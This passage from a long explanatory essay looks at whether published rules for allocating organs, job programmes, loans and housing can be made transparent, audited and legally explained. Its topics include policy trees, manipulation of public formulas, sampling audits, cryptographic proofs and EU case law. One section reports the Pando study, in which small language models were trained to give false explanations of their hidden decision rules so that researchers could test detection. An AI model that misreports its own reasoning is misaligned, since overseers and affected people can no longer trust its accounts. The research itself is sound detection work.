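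Oin and colleagues next ran all the managers for 20,000 steps on newly generated networks. The rule based on savings alone worked well only where everyone had the same number of links. The planner started well on two of the four kinds of network but later declined. The rule based on savings and links kept cooperation high on all four, with about as little inequality as if everyone had cooperated and shared equally. As in the power-grid study, the rule did better than the planner it was copied from, perhaps because it left out behavior that suited only the planner's short training games. The small errors in the table also come from those short games, so they do not measure how closely the rule matches the planner on new networks over longer periods.

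The 46-line table is short enough to publish but would be hard to defend to the people it affects. When a pool's members have middling savings, a person at its centre with two links receives nearly half of the pool outright, while one with four to six links receives almost nothing extra. The planner was trained only to raise average savings, and it learned this distinction because doing so raised them. The people in the study were simulated, so none of them could ask why someone with more links should receive so much less.

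## What a short, public rule costs in accuracy, fairness and gaming

In the money-sharing game, the one-line formula cost players a modest part of their total earnings. The loss is harder to measure when a rule allocates kidneys or training courses, because nobody can observe the same year under two rules. Researchers estimate it from past records or simulations. Those estimates usually leave out the further loss that may occur when people who know a published rule change the information that goes into it.

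### A points formula for kidneys

The United States has far fewer donated kidneys than patients waiting for one. In the late 2000s, policymakers proposed a new points formula to rank the patients. It combined the years of life a patient could expect to gain from the transplant, time on dialysis, how hard the patient was to match, and the quality of the kidney. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *Fairness, Efficiency, and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation*, asked whether a computer could find better weights for the same criteria. Their method starts from an optimised allocation and compresses it into points:

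1. The computer takes past records of patients and kidneys. It finds the allocation that adds the most years of life within chosen fairness limits, such as a minimum share of kidneys for each age group.
2. For each limit, it calculates a price, which is the number of life years that loosening the limit by one kidney would add.
3. It adjusts the life years from each possible transplant by these prices, so a transplant that helps to meet a limit counts for more.
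4. It uses linear regression to find the weights on the permitted criteria that come closest to the adjusted figures.

Suppose there are 100 kidneys for 180 patients. Sixty younger patients would each gain ten years, another sixty younger ones would each gain seven, and sixty older patients would each gain five. If no kidneys are reserved, the best allocation adds 880 years. If at least 20 must go to older patients, the best total is 840, so each reserved kidney reduces the total by two years. Adding two years to every older patient's figure makes it equal to that of the younger patients who would gain seven. If the formula does not include age, the regression has to produce roughly the same effect through other criteria, such as time on dialysis.

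Nobody could use the optimised allocation as a policy, because it relies on knowing which kidneys will arrive later. The points formula uses only information about the kidney on offer and the patients waiting that day.

Bertsimas and colleagues tested their formula with the policymakers' own data and simulation tools. It had the same form and criteria as the proposed formula and met the same fairness limits, but its simulated transplants added 8% more years of life. The proposal's weights could therefore have been improved without making the formula harder to read. The 8% doesn't measure what is lost by using points, because both policies were points formulas. In other simulations, relaxing certain fairness limits raised the gain by as much as 30%, so the choice of limits could matter more than the fine-tuning of the weights. Policymakers later dropped the proposal, and no patient received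 a kidney under either formula.

### The score that allocates lungs

Bertsimas and Trichakis later worked on a formula that did go into use. In 2018, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the American allocation rules, began moving all organs to composite scores. A composite score is a points table, whereas the older rules first sorted patients into classes. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes how the researchers used machine learning, simulation and optimisation to let the network compare many sets of weights. The network has used the resulting score to allocate all lungs from deceased donors since March 9, 2023. Simulations had projected about 20% fewer deaths on the waiting list.

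The first year went at least as well as that. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, reports in *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* that transplants rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting. Removals from the list because a patient had died or become too sick fell from 24 to 17. Comparing one year with the next cannot separate the score's effect from that of other changes, such as a larger supply of donors. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early evidence, also finds more transplants and fewer deaths on the list.

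The simulations behind the score contained an error, however. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (2025) reports that the network changed the points for blood type in September 2023 to give patients with type O better access. Because the score is a sum of separate components, the network could correct the blood type points without changing the rest.

A larger change came in 2026. Since 2023, some organ procurement organisations, which collect organs and offer them to hospitals, had increasingly skipped patients on the ranked list. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* links the rise to the new score. To make the list easier to follow, the network's board gave more weight to short journeys. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* puts the increase at 10% to 15% of the score, with every other part shrinking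 in proportion:

| Part of the score | Old points | New points |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Being hard to match (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being a child or a past living donor | 25 | 23.6 |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

Small changes like these can reverse a ranking. Suppose a distant patient earns 50% of the non-distance points and 20% of the distance points, while a nearby patient earns 42% and 80%. The distant patient leads 47.0 to 45.8 under the old weights, but the nearby patient leads 47.7 to 45.5 under the new ones, even though neither patient's health has changed.

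Patients' groups contested the rule itself. In a letter of February 24, 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other organisations cited modelling, discussed by the network's lung committee, in which moving points from blood type and short stature to travel increased deaths on the waiting list, especially among patients who are hard to match. They also argued that the skipping had largely resolved itself for lungs and that the board had overridden the committee's unanimous advice. The board was using an emergency procedure that allowed public comment to follow within six months (OPTN, 2026). The new weights took effect on May 7, and patients were still sending objections to HRSA in June.

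Because the weights were public, the groups could make a specific complaint that named the lines that lost points, identified the patients who would suffer and cited a forecast of the harm. But publication gave them no power over the board, and the change applied to patients before the public had commented.

Lungs were the first organ to get a composite score. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) describes work towards one for kidneys. In February 2026 the network was convening its committees only for urgent safety and operational matters.

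### How policy trees choose among programmes

A points formula ranks people for one scarce good, but an employment office has to choose among several courses for each job seeker. It could use a policy tree, which is the short decision tree whose course assignments have the highest total estimated benefit. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Athey and Wager, 2021) shows how to estimate those benefits from past records.

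A person's score for each option starts as a model's prediction, such as the number of months she would work after a computer course. If she actually took the course, the method corrects the prediction:

score = prediction + (actual result − prediction) ÷ probability of taking that option.

Suppose the model predicts that a woman who took the course will work for 18 months, and she works for 20. If one in five people like her took the course, her score is 18 + 2 ÷ 0.2, or 28. The two-month difference is counted five times because she also represents four similar people who did not take the course. A single score can therefore be far off, but the errors tend to cancel over many people. In large samples, the averages are accurate if either the predictions or the probabilities of taking the course are right.

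Athey and Wager prove that the tree with the highest total score falls short of the best tree of the permitted size by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so quadrupling the cases roughly halves the shortfall. They compare the tree only with others of the permitted size, so their result doesn't show how much an office loses by insisting on a short tree.

### What short trees cost in Switzerland

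*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* estimates that loss with records of 64,262 people who were unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. The options were no programme, job-search help, an employment programme, or a vocational, computer or language course. The researchers measured how many of the next 31 months people worked. They used plain predictions as scores because trees fitted to such scores had done better in other researchers' simulations.

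The researchers' trees used at most three questions, about age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree. They compared the trees with a black box that gave each person the option with the highest score. They measured fairness with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the choice of programme is unrelated to sex and nationality and 1 if the relation is as strong as possible. The results come from records they had set aside for testing.

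| Policy | Months in work | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual choices | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Black box | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| Black box adjusted for fairness | 18.15 | 0.028 |
| Tree that may use sex and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree that may not use them | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Readable tree adjusted for fairness | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Computer course for everybody | 17.87 | 0 |

Under the short tree, people work about 0.29 months less on average than under the black box, or nine days in two and a half years. This may overstate the loss, because the black box picks the option with the highest estimated score and the researchers appear to value the policies by those same estimates. A score that is too high by chance therefore counts in the black box's favour.

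The researchers call the loss of nine days relatively low. The last row shows why it is low. Choosing a course for each person adds only 0.30 months of work compared with sending everybody on a computer course, and the short trees without sex and nationality keep about 3% of that gain. An office that wanted a readable rule could have used a single line, sending everybody on a computer course, and lost almost nothing more. Across 10,000 job seekers, though, the nine days add up to some 2,900 months of work.

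Better rules alone do not account for the 3.4-month difference between the caseworkers and the trees. Caseworkers assigned only about a quarter of people to any programme, while all the computed policies assign everyone to one of the programmes and ignore the cost of places. The estimates also assume that the records contain everything that affected both the caseworkers' choices and people's chances of finding work.

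The tree could not use sex or nationality, but its course assignments still differed by them about four times as strongly as the caseworkers' had. Past earnings and degrees differ between the groups, and because the tree asks only three questions, each one affects many people's assignments. The black box did much better on the same measure. That fits the concern behind Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem that some more complex rule can always improve on a simple one. However, the theorem is about who gets a scarce good, while the Swiss measure only compares who goes on which course.

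### What the fairness adjustment does to the rule

To fix this, the researchers replaced each person's earnings, age and degree with ranks among people of the same sex and nationality. A tree fitted to these ranks sends similar shares of each group to each course. They then converted the earnings ranks back into francs. A cut-off at the 40th percentile might be 50,000 francs for Swiss men and 25,000 for foreign women, so the final rule has a separate branch for each of the four groups.

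The adjustment cut Cramér's V from 0.266 to 0.077 and left average employment unchanged, but some people lost work and others gained it. About 4.9% of people were in groups that lost one or two months of work on average, and about 5.0% were in groups that gained as much. Both sets of people were older than the rest and had earned much less, so the adjustment mostly moved opportunities among people who were already struggling to find work.

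The adjusted tree is also harder to contest. Applicants can see that its earnings limits differ by sex or nationality, and some operators may not lawfully use such limits at all. When many people fall exactly on a cut-off, the tree sends a fixed share of them each way at random. This can affect a large group when the tree splits on a yes-or-no fact, such as whether someone has a degree. A woman in that group who knows the rule and her own record still couldn't work out which course she should have been offered. She would need proof that the office had conducted the random draw honestly.

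### Colombia's poverty score

None of these estimates accounts for people changing their answers once they know the rule. Colombia is an example of what can happen when they do, or when somebody else changes the answers for them. From 1994, municipalities there interviewed households about their housing, possessions, schooling and work, and a formula turned the answers into a poverty score. Households below a threshold qualified for subsidised health insurance and other programmes.

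Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the scores recorded up to 2003. At first, the number of households changed smoothly from one score to the next. After local officials received the formula in the late 1990s, many households scored just below the threshold and far fewer just above it. Real differences in poverty would not be expected to produce a sharp drop exactly at an administrative threshold, so the pattern points to manipulated scores.

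Camacho and Conover also found a larger jump in municipalities where mayoral elections were more competitive. Even before the formula became known, some politicians had timed the interviews around elections. Both findings suggest that officials used the score to win votes. Households may also have hidden possessions or given false answers, but the bunching cannot show how much of the change they caused.

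The formula reached officials who controlled the records and had something to gain from changing them. Keeping it from applicants would not have stopped those officials, so the case supports a narrower conclusion than the warning against publishing formulas that people often draw from it. If households and journalists had also known the formula, some of them might have noticed a neighbour whose score did not match her house.

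### A formula for phone users in Kenya

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment on people who knew the rule. Some lenders in Kenya decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. The researchers recruited about 1,500 people there and had them install an app that recorded calls, texts and other phone use.

The researchers first paid participants to change one habit at a time, such as the number of calls they missed in a week. The responses showed how hard each habit was to change. Participants then earned money if a formula classified them a certain way, for example as having a high income. Some of the formulas came from ordinary machine learning, and others from a method that accounted for manipulation. The researchers showed the formula to only some participants.

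The method assumes that people change a habit until a further change is no longer worth the trouble. Suppose each extra unit of a habit adds β points, each point is worth one shilling, and changing the habit by *m* units costs *cm*²/2 shillings' worth of effort. The person does best with

*m* = β/*c*,

which adds β²/*c* points to her score. If everybody gained the same number of points, the lender could raise the pass mark and keep the same ranking. The harm comes from differences in cost:

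| | Points gained at weight 2 | Points gained at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Person who can change easily (*c* = 1) | 4 | 1 |
| Person who finds it hard (*c* = 4) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Unearned lead | 3 | 0.75 |

Halving the weight cuts the unearned lead to a quarter. Ordinary machine learning doesn't account for this, because it fits the weights to habits recorded before anyone had a reason to change them. Björkegren and colleagues instead choose the weights that will predict best after people respond to them. This moves weight away from habits that are easy to change, even if they predicted income well in the original data.

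In the experiment, the manipulation-resistant formulas predicted better than the ordinary ones when participants knew how the formula worked. An operator that plans to publish its rule should therefore design it to resist manipulation from the start. But the payments in the experiment were small. People might go to much more trouble to get a flat or a large loan, so how they acted for small payments may not predict what they would do.

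The same arithmetic suggests why short rules are easier to game. If one input has a weight of 4 and a cost of 1, a person can gain 16 points by changing it. If four such inputs have a weight of 1 each, changing all of them gains only 4 points. A short rule puts more weight on each input, so those inputs have to be harder to change. A large Rashomon set helps because an operator with many equally accurate rules can pick one whose inputs are hard to manipulate.

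### False records and real changes

In Colombia, the records became false, because households listed as poor were no poorer than before. In Kenya, the phone records stayed accurate because participants did make different calls, but those calls did not make anyone richer, so the records became less useful for estimating income. A borrower who pays off a debt to qualify for a loan improves both her record and her chance of repaying, which is what the bank wants.

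Checking documents only stops people from submitting false records. Aldport can confirm a court order with the court and months of homelessness with the hostels. But its four-line tree would still give a family that has been homeless for five months a reason to turn down a relative's spare room, and a tenant who could settle her arrears might let the landlord go to court instead. Neither the family nor the tenant has lied, and the city has made their situation worse. The city could avoid this by giving families at risk of eviction the same points as those already under a court order, though it would then need other evidence of risk.

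Vredenburgh wants people to be able to change their conduct to meet a rule. An operator should welcome such a change only if it improves what the rule is meant to measure. The bank gains when someone repays a debt to meet its rule, but an extra month in a hostel does not benefit Aldport.

A rule's inputs can be wrong even when the person concerned hasn't manipulated them. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports on a proposed class action over a race-based adjustment that hospitals used when measuring kidney function. The plaintiffs say the adjustment made Black patients wait longer. The defendant, the United Network for Organ Sharing, answers that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals should calculate the figure. A patient could check every line of a public allocation rule and still lose years of waiting time because of how a hospital calculated one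 of the rule's inputs.

### When an operator can afford to publish

How easily people can game a rule depends mostly on its inputs. Age and past earnings, which the Swiss trees use, come from official records, and nobody can change them after losing a job. Answers about household possessions are much easier to falsify, especially if the interviewer has an interest in the result. If a rule depends on such answers, the operator needs independent checks, including checks on its own staff. It should not rely on secrecy, because officials, advisers and repeat applicants may learn a secret formula long before an ordinary applicant does.

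The reward for concealment also matters, and an operator can often reduce it. Suppose a benefit pays £100 a month to anyone with a score of 47 or less and nothing at 48. Someone who scores 48 can then gain £100 a month by lying to lower their score by one point. If the payment instead falls by £10 for each point above 47, the same lie gains only £10. Aldport cannot reduce the reward gradually because it allocates whole flats, so it has to rely more on checking claims and on inputs that families have no reason to distort.

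Somebody also has to accept the measured loss and answer for it. For the Swiss tree, a named official would have to agree to nine fewer days of work per person, after seeing that giving everybody the same course would do nearly as well as the tree. The estimate should cover the worst-affected groups as well as the average, and the operator should repeat it after publication, once people have had time to respond to the rule. The lung network had a forecast of which patients its new weights would harm. Its board gave a reason for going ahead, but those patients could comment only once the weights were in force.

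## How outsiders can check that the published rule is the one in use

The lung patients' groups could object to particular weights because the network allocates lungs by the score it publishes. People who live under a surrogate rule cannot count on the published rule being the one in use. Suppose Aldport keeps its model secret and publishes the four-line tree as a description of it. The city itself fitted the tree, chose it and measured its fidelity. Many other trees would fit the same decisions about equally well, and the city can publish whichever it prefers. Two trees might each match the model for 95% of households, although one uses court orders and the other uses rent arrears. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that a surrogate can make an unfair policy look fair.

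### Why explanations do not settle a dispute

Developers looking for faults in their own model want the most informative explanation, but a bank accused of discrimination would rather give one that the customer cannot dispute. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that explanations produced after a decision are too ambiguous to be much use in a conflict like this.

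Bordt and colleagues used standard datasets and methods. Four common explanation methods gave markedly different accounts of the same prediction about a person. In a set of German credit records with 20 facts about each applicant, every applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. On medical data, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but the explanations could differ even when the models agreed about a patient. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complex model has no single true reason for a decision. A judge therefore has no standard for deciding which explanation is right.

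A surrogate rule has the same weakness as an account of the model's reasons. But it also predicts the decision for each household, and each prediction is either right or wrong. Bordt and colleagues likewise advise that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the operator's explanations and test the model's decisions directly.

### What one person can find out

Suppose a nightclub bouncer turns a man away and blames his white shoes. The man can see that his shoes are white, but not whether other people in white shoes got in. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) applies this comparison to decisions made by a remote computer system, and proves that a person who gets one decision and one explanation cannot establish that the explanation is true, because a false one can fit everything they can check. If Marta's letter gives the length of her homelessness as the reason, she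 can compare the figure with her file but cannot tell whether it decided her case.

Groups that look for discrimination often send in pairs of testers who differ in only one respect. Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how many pairs this would take, using neural networks trained on the German credit records. They changed only four fields in each applicant's record: employment, age, sex and marital status (a single field), and whether the applicant was foreign. Changing all four altered 4.25% of the decisions, and changing only sex and marital status altered 0.27%. They estimated that a tester would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second for 99% confidence. At the rates they measured, those numbers actually give 99.9% confidence, and about 110 and 1,700 pairs would be enough for 99%. Either way, Marta can't apply for a flat that many times, and an operator can block anyone who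 sends too many test cases.

### Comparing many decisions with the rule

Many people's real decisions can provide the evidence that one person lacks. An auditor draws cases at random, applies the published rule to each file and counts how often the result differs from the actual decision. If the two disagree in a share *m* of all cases, the chance of finding no mismatch in *n* random cases is

(1 − *m*)^*n*.

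With *m* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is about 4.9%. So an auditor who finds no mismatch in 300 cases can say with 95% confidence that the true mismatch rate is below about 1%. With 100 cases the limit is about 3%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.3%.

Under a replacement rule, even one mismatch is an error. For a surrogate, the auditor compares the number of mismatches with the operator's stated fidelity. If Aldport claims 95% fidelity, about 15 mismatches in 300 cases would fit the claim. Thirty would put the true mismatch rate between about 7% and 14%, and the city would have to correct its leaflet.

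Measuring fidelity within a small group takes a larger sample. If one household in 20 includes a disabled person, a sample of 300 contains about 15 such households. Even if the auditor finds no mismatches among those 15, the group's mismatch rate could be as high as 18%. The auditor needs about 300 cases from each group to make the same claim about each.

The method also depends on who picks the cases. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a sample chosen by the operator can mislead auditors, which is a reason for someone else to choose it. Relying on volunteers would also skew the sample, because people who think their refusal was wrong are more likely to hand over their letters. According to *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), random selection is the best strategy when a model is flexible enough to fit almost anything, though it comes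 with no guarantee.

Pooling cases works much less well for checking separate explanations than for checking a single rule. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied users who combine their decisions and explanations to check whether the explanations fit the model, when each explanation holds only for people fairly similar to its recipient. They prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people an explanation covers. If an explanation covers one applicant in 1,000, a group would need about 300,000 cases to find 300 that test it. Every case tests the four-line tree, because the tree covers everybody.

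With many inputs, the share of people an explanation covers can become tiny. In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's artificial example, an explanation that is right more than five-sixths of the time covers fewer than one person in a billion with 20 inputs. They conclude that users often cannot verify such explanations without an auditor who has access to the model. They also warn that an explanation may pass this check and still mislead in other ways.

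### Inspection by a regulator or court

A regulator or a court's expert may be able to run the model on invented cases. This removes the difficulty with small groups, because the expert can invent 300 households with a disabled member instead of waiting for them to apply. Bordt and colleagues also describe fuller access, in which the examiner sees the source code and training data and can retrain the system with different settings, but they add that an examiner may lack the resources to use it well. Partial access was not enough for the teachers' expert in Houston.

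AI can now do part of this work. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records from a stroke trial and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay. The language model GPT-6 Astra could only send each model data for invented patients and see the predictions. It audited every flawed copy three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits, usually within about 15 minutes. All three failures involved the smallest of the reversed effects.

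The audits also produced many false or trivial alarms. Of the reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these were real but small irregularities, though 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. A regulator would have to check each report before acting on it. The prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a purpose-written script found all 24 flaws, so the study does not show how well a language model finds faults nobody anticipated.

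GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula describing each model. These formulas matched the models' scores with an average *R*² of 0.976, but half had 128 terms or more. An analyst's formulas, with 42 terms, reached 0.959. Both sets are useful to an inspector but too long for a leaflet.

### Recovering a rule from a model that will not explain itself

Some operators may let a language model make decisions and ask it for its reasons. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider can work out the model's rule if those reasons are missing or false. They trained 720 small language models to follow hidden decision trees when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. Each model received ten facts per case and used one to four of them. A third learned to explain their true rule, a third to give a false rule based on other facts, and the rest had no training in explanation.

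Another language model was then given ten of the deciding model's decisions, wrote down the rule it inferred, and used that rule to predict 90 more. In some tests it also received the output of a tool that examines the deciding model's internal workings. The table shows how many predictions were right for the models that had not been trained to explain their decisions. Guessing would be right about half the time.

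| Facts used by the hidden tree | Ten decisions only | Ten decisions and the best internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% |

The best tool estimates how strongly each fact affects the decision. Tools that translate the model's internal states into words or trace its circuits gave no reliable benefit. Honest explanations helped more, raising average accuracy across all tree sizes from 73.0% to 81.8%. With false explanations, accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 75.0% when the investigator ignored them, a difference within the margin of error. But the investigator named facts from the false rule more often than expected by chance.

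The poor results for larger trees come mainly from a lack of data. A tree that uses four facts has 16 endings in this study, so ten cases cannot reach all of them. A program restricted to tree rules, which took a vote among the trees that fitted the ten cases, did hardly better, at 58.2%. Zhong and colleagues also chose the ten cases at random, whereas an inspector could choose each new case based on the earlier answers. Their models are small and their rules artificial, so a real system could be harder to read.

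Checking a published rule is much easier than discovering an unknown one. A false rule based on unrelated facts would agree with the model's decisions about half the time, so its chance of matching all of ten cases would be roughly one in a thousand. Ten cases are therefore enough to expose such a rule, though too few to discover the true one. A false rule that agrees with the model 95% of the time would usually match all ten, so an auditor needs the larger samples to detect it.

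### Committing to a rule before deciding

All these tests assume that the inspector examines the same model that decided people's cases, but an operator could hand over a different version. To address this, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose using cryptography to ensure what they call *procedural regularity*, which means that an operator announces a rule in advance and applies it consistently in all cases. They argue that an operator can demonstrate this while disclosing only part of the system.

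The basic tool is a *commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. In January, Aldport could combine its model file, the 40% threshold and a long random number, and run them through a standard function that turns any file into a short code. It would then publish the code and print it on every letter. Nobody can learn anything useful about the model from the code, and the city has no practical way to find a different model that produces the same code. If Marta goes to court in June, the city gives the judge's expert the file and the random number. The expert recomputes the code, compares it with the one on Marta's letter, and runs the model on Marta's record.

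If the codes differ, the city has handed over the wrong model or threshold. If they match but the model gives Marta an offer, the city did not follow its own policy. A code also proves little if the city published it after the decisions. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a public record-keeping system for secret government rules to prevent back-dating.

A commitment can also limit the choice of surrogate. Hinns and colleagues found that an auditor may be unable to recognise a hand-picked counterfactual explanation, even with full access to the procedure, because so many valid ones exist. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures rather than later detection. Aldport could commit in advance to the data, size limit and software it will use to extract its tree. An expert with access to the model could then repeat the extraction and confirm that the leaflet shows the resulting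 tree, rather than one Aldport picked from twenty.

### Proving a decision without revealing the model

With a commitment alone, somebody still has to see the model to check a decision. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this. It lets the operator convince anyone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, designed such a system for a bank that wants to keep its model confidential:

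1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model and to the settings of its explanation method.
2. A customer submits her details.
3. The bank returns a decision, an explanation and a proof that it computed the explanation correctly with the committed model.
4. The customer's software checks the proof without seeing the model.

The explanation method uses random cases similar to the customer's. The bank could benefit from picking these cases itself, so the bank and the customer each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine the cases. Aldport and a tenants' association could draw the 300 cases for a sampling audit in the same way.

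Yadav and colleagues tested the system on neural networks with only two layers of 16 units. Three papers from 2026 report the overhead for parts or all of a language model: *NanoZK*, *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The last of these measured an earlier system, zkLLM.

| What the proof covers | Time to produce | Time to check | Source |
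|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation from a very small network | 1.2 to 4.9 minutes | 0.1 to 0.3 seconds | Yadav and colleagues |
| Part of one layer of a language model | 5 to 6.5 seconds | 0.02 seconds | *NanoZK* |
| One block of a language model | 41 seconds | 0.2 seconds | *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* |
| One full run of a model with seven billion parameters | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |

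Rerunning the single block took 0.09 seconds. Producing the proof took about 450 times as long, and checking it took twice as long as rerunning the block. Proofs are therefore worthwhile only if the checker is not allowed to have the model. General-purpose methods can add far more overhead, which *Jolt Atlas* (2026) puts at 100,000 to a million times the computation needed to run the program normally. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also presents a method that takes milliseconds, but it replaces the usual cryptographic assumptions with different ones.

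*zkComposer* (2026) warns that such delays severely harm users' experience of an AI service. They would matter less for a housing list, where families wait weeks for a letter. At the speeds Yadav and colleagues report, one server could produce proofs for 3,000 letters in two and a half to ten days. Aldport's model is larger than their networks, but it may be of a kind that is easier to prove. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes methods that reduce the computation needed to prove which path a case took through a decision tree. Checking that the model matches the commitment once added a lot of computation, but in *Artemis* (2024), Lycklama, Viand and colleagues cut that overhead from 11.5 times to 1.1 times for one image model.

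A proof that the committed model made a decision does not show that the leaflet describes the model well. To show that, the city would have to prove the model's decisions on a random sample, so that anyone could compare them with the tree. The proof also doesn't cover anything that happens outside the computation, such as a coordinator's decision to override the score.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could also commit to a model that was corrupt from the start. A proof of training would help to guard against this, and *ZKBoost* (2026) presents one for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. Such a proof shows that the operator trained the model as it claimed, but the training data may still be biased or wrong, and so may the record used in each decision. If Aldport's file wrongly says that Marta has been homeless for four months, the city can still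 give her a valid proof that it correctly applied the committed model to that figure and got a refusal.

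## What European law requires an operator to explain

Even with proof that Aldport applied its secret model correctly, Marta would not know why the city told her to wait. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, entitles her and others subject to certain automated decisions to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". This could require the city to describe the rule it actually applied, or only to give her a useful account, which a surrogate rule might provide.

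### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Operators may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An operator that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Automated decisions of this kind may use health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, so Aldport would have to justify using hospital visits.

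Lenders often buy their scores from a credit bureau, which makes it unclear who made the decision. In a case the EU's Court of Justice decided on 7 December 2023, a rejected loan applicant had asked the German bureau SCHUFA how it calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that it had not made the decision. The lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, compares this to ping-pong, with the bank blaming SCHUFA for a refusal and SCHUFA replying that it had only supplied a probability.

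According to the law firm Heuking (2026), the court ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if someone else's decision, such as whether to grant a loan, depends decisively on it. The bureau then has to explain the score. This makes sense because the bank may not know how the bureau calculated it.

Under the ruling, a private company that calculated Aldport's risk estimates would be making automated decisions if housing officers nearly always followed them, even though an officer signed each letter. The reasoning is less certain to apply when the city runs the model itself, because the 2023 case concerned two separate organisations.

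### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading case on what the explanation must contain is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the case as CK because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had found that she could not be relied on to pay. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told CK.

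D&B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This does little to help someone dispute a score. Suppose a bureau rates three facts about a customer at 90, 80 and 10, averages them to get 60, and requires 70. The customer learns from the words "equal weighting" that each fact counts for a third, but not that the fact rated 10 pulled her score below 70.

The information also seemed to be false. The score D&B sent CK showed very good credit standing, but according to the profile behind the refusal, she could not afford €10 a month.

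D&B lost in October 2019 and the judgment became final, but CK still got no explanation. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that D&B had done enough, although the company had supplied nothing new since the judgment. CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data that D&B had used to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
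- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that D&B gave CK on each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The last item is easy to overlook. Aldport's points table gives a household two points for a child under five, so a family can lose its offer when the child turns five. An applicant who knew only that the city considers children's ages could not work out which birthday matters.

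With all four items, CK could have recalculated her own score. The expert also wanted D&B to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule, covering the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the information was true. This resembles the sampling audits that outsiders can use to test a published rule, but the list may contain other people's personal data.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires all this. The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after D&B lost the first case.

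### The procedure and principles actually applied

The Court of Justice held that CK could require D&B to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. It described this as a genuine right to an explanation. The right's main purpose is to let people exercise their other rights under Article 22, including the right to contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

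The court did not adopt the expert's list. It ruled that people need a concise explanation they can understand, so neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse its operator from giving an explanation. The person must be able to understand which of her data the operator used. For profiling like D&B's, the court suggested that the Vienna judges could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result. But it left that decision to them, so an operator cannot assume that one counterfactual will always be enough.

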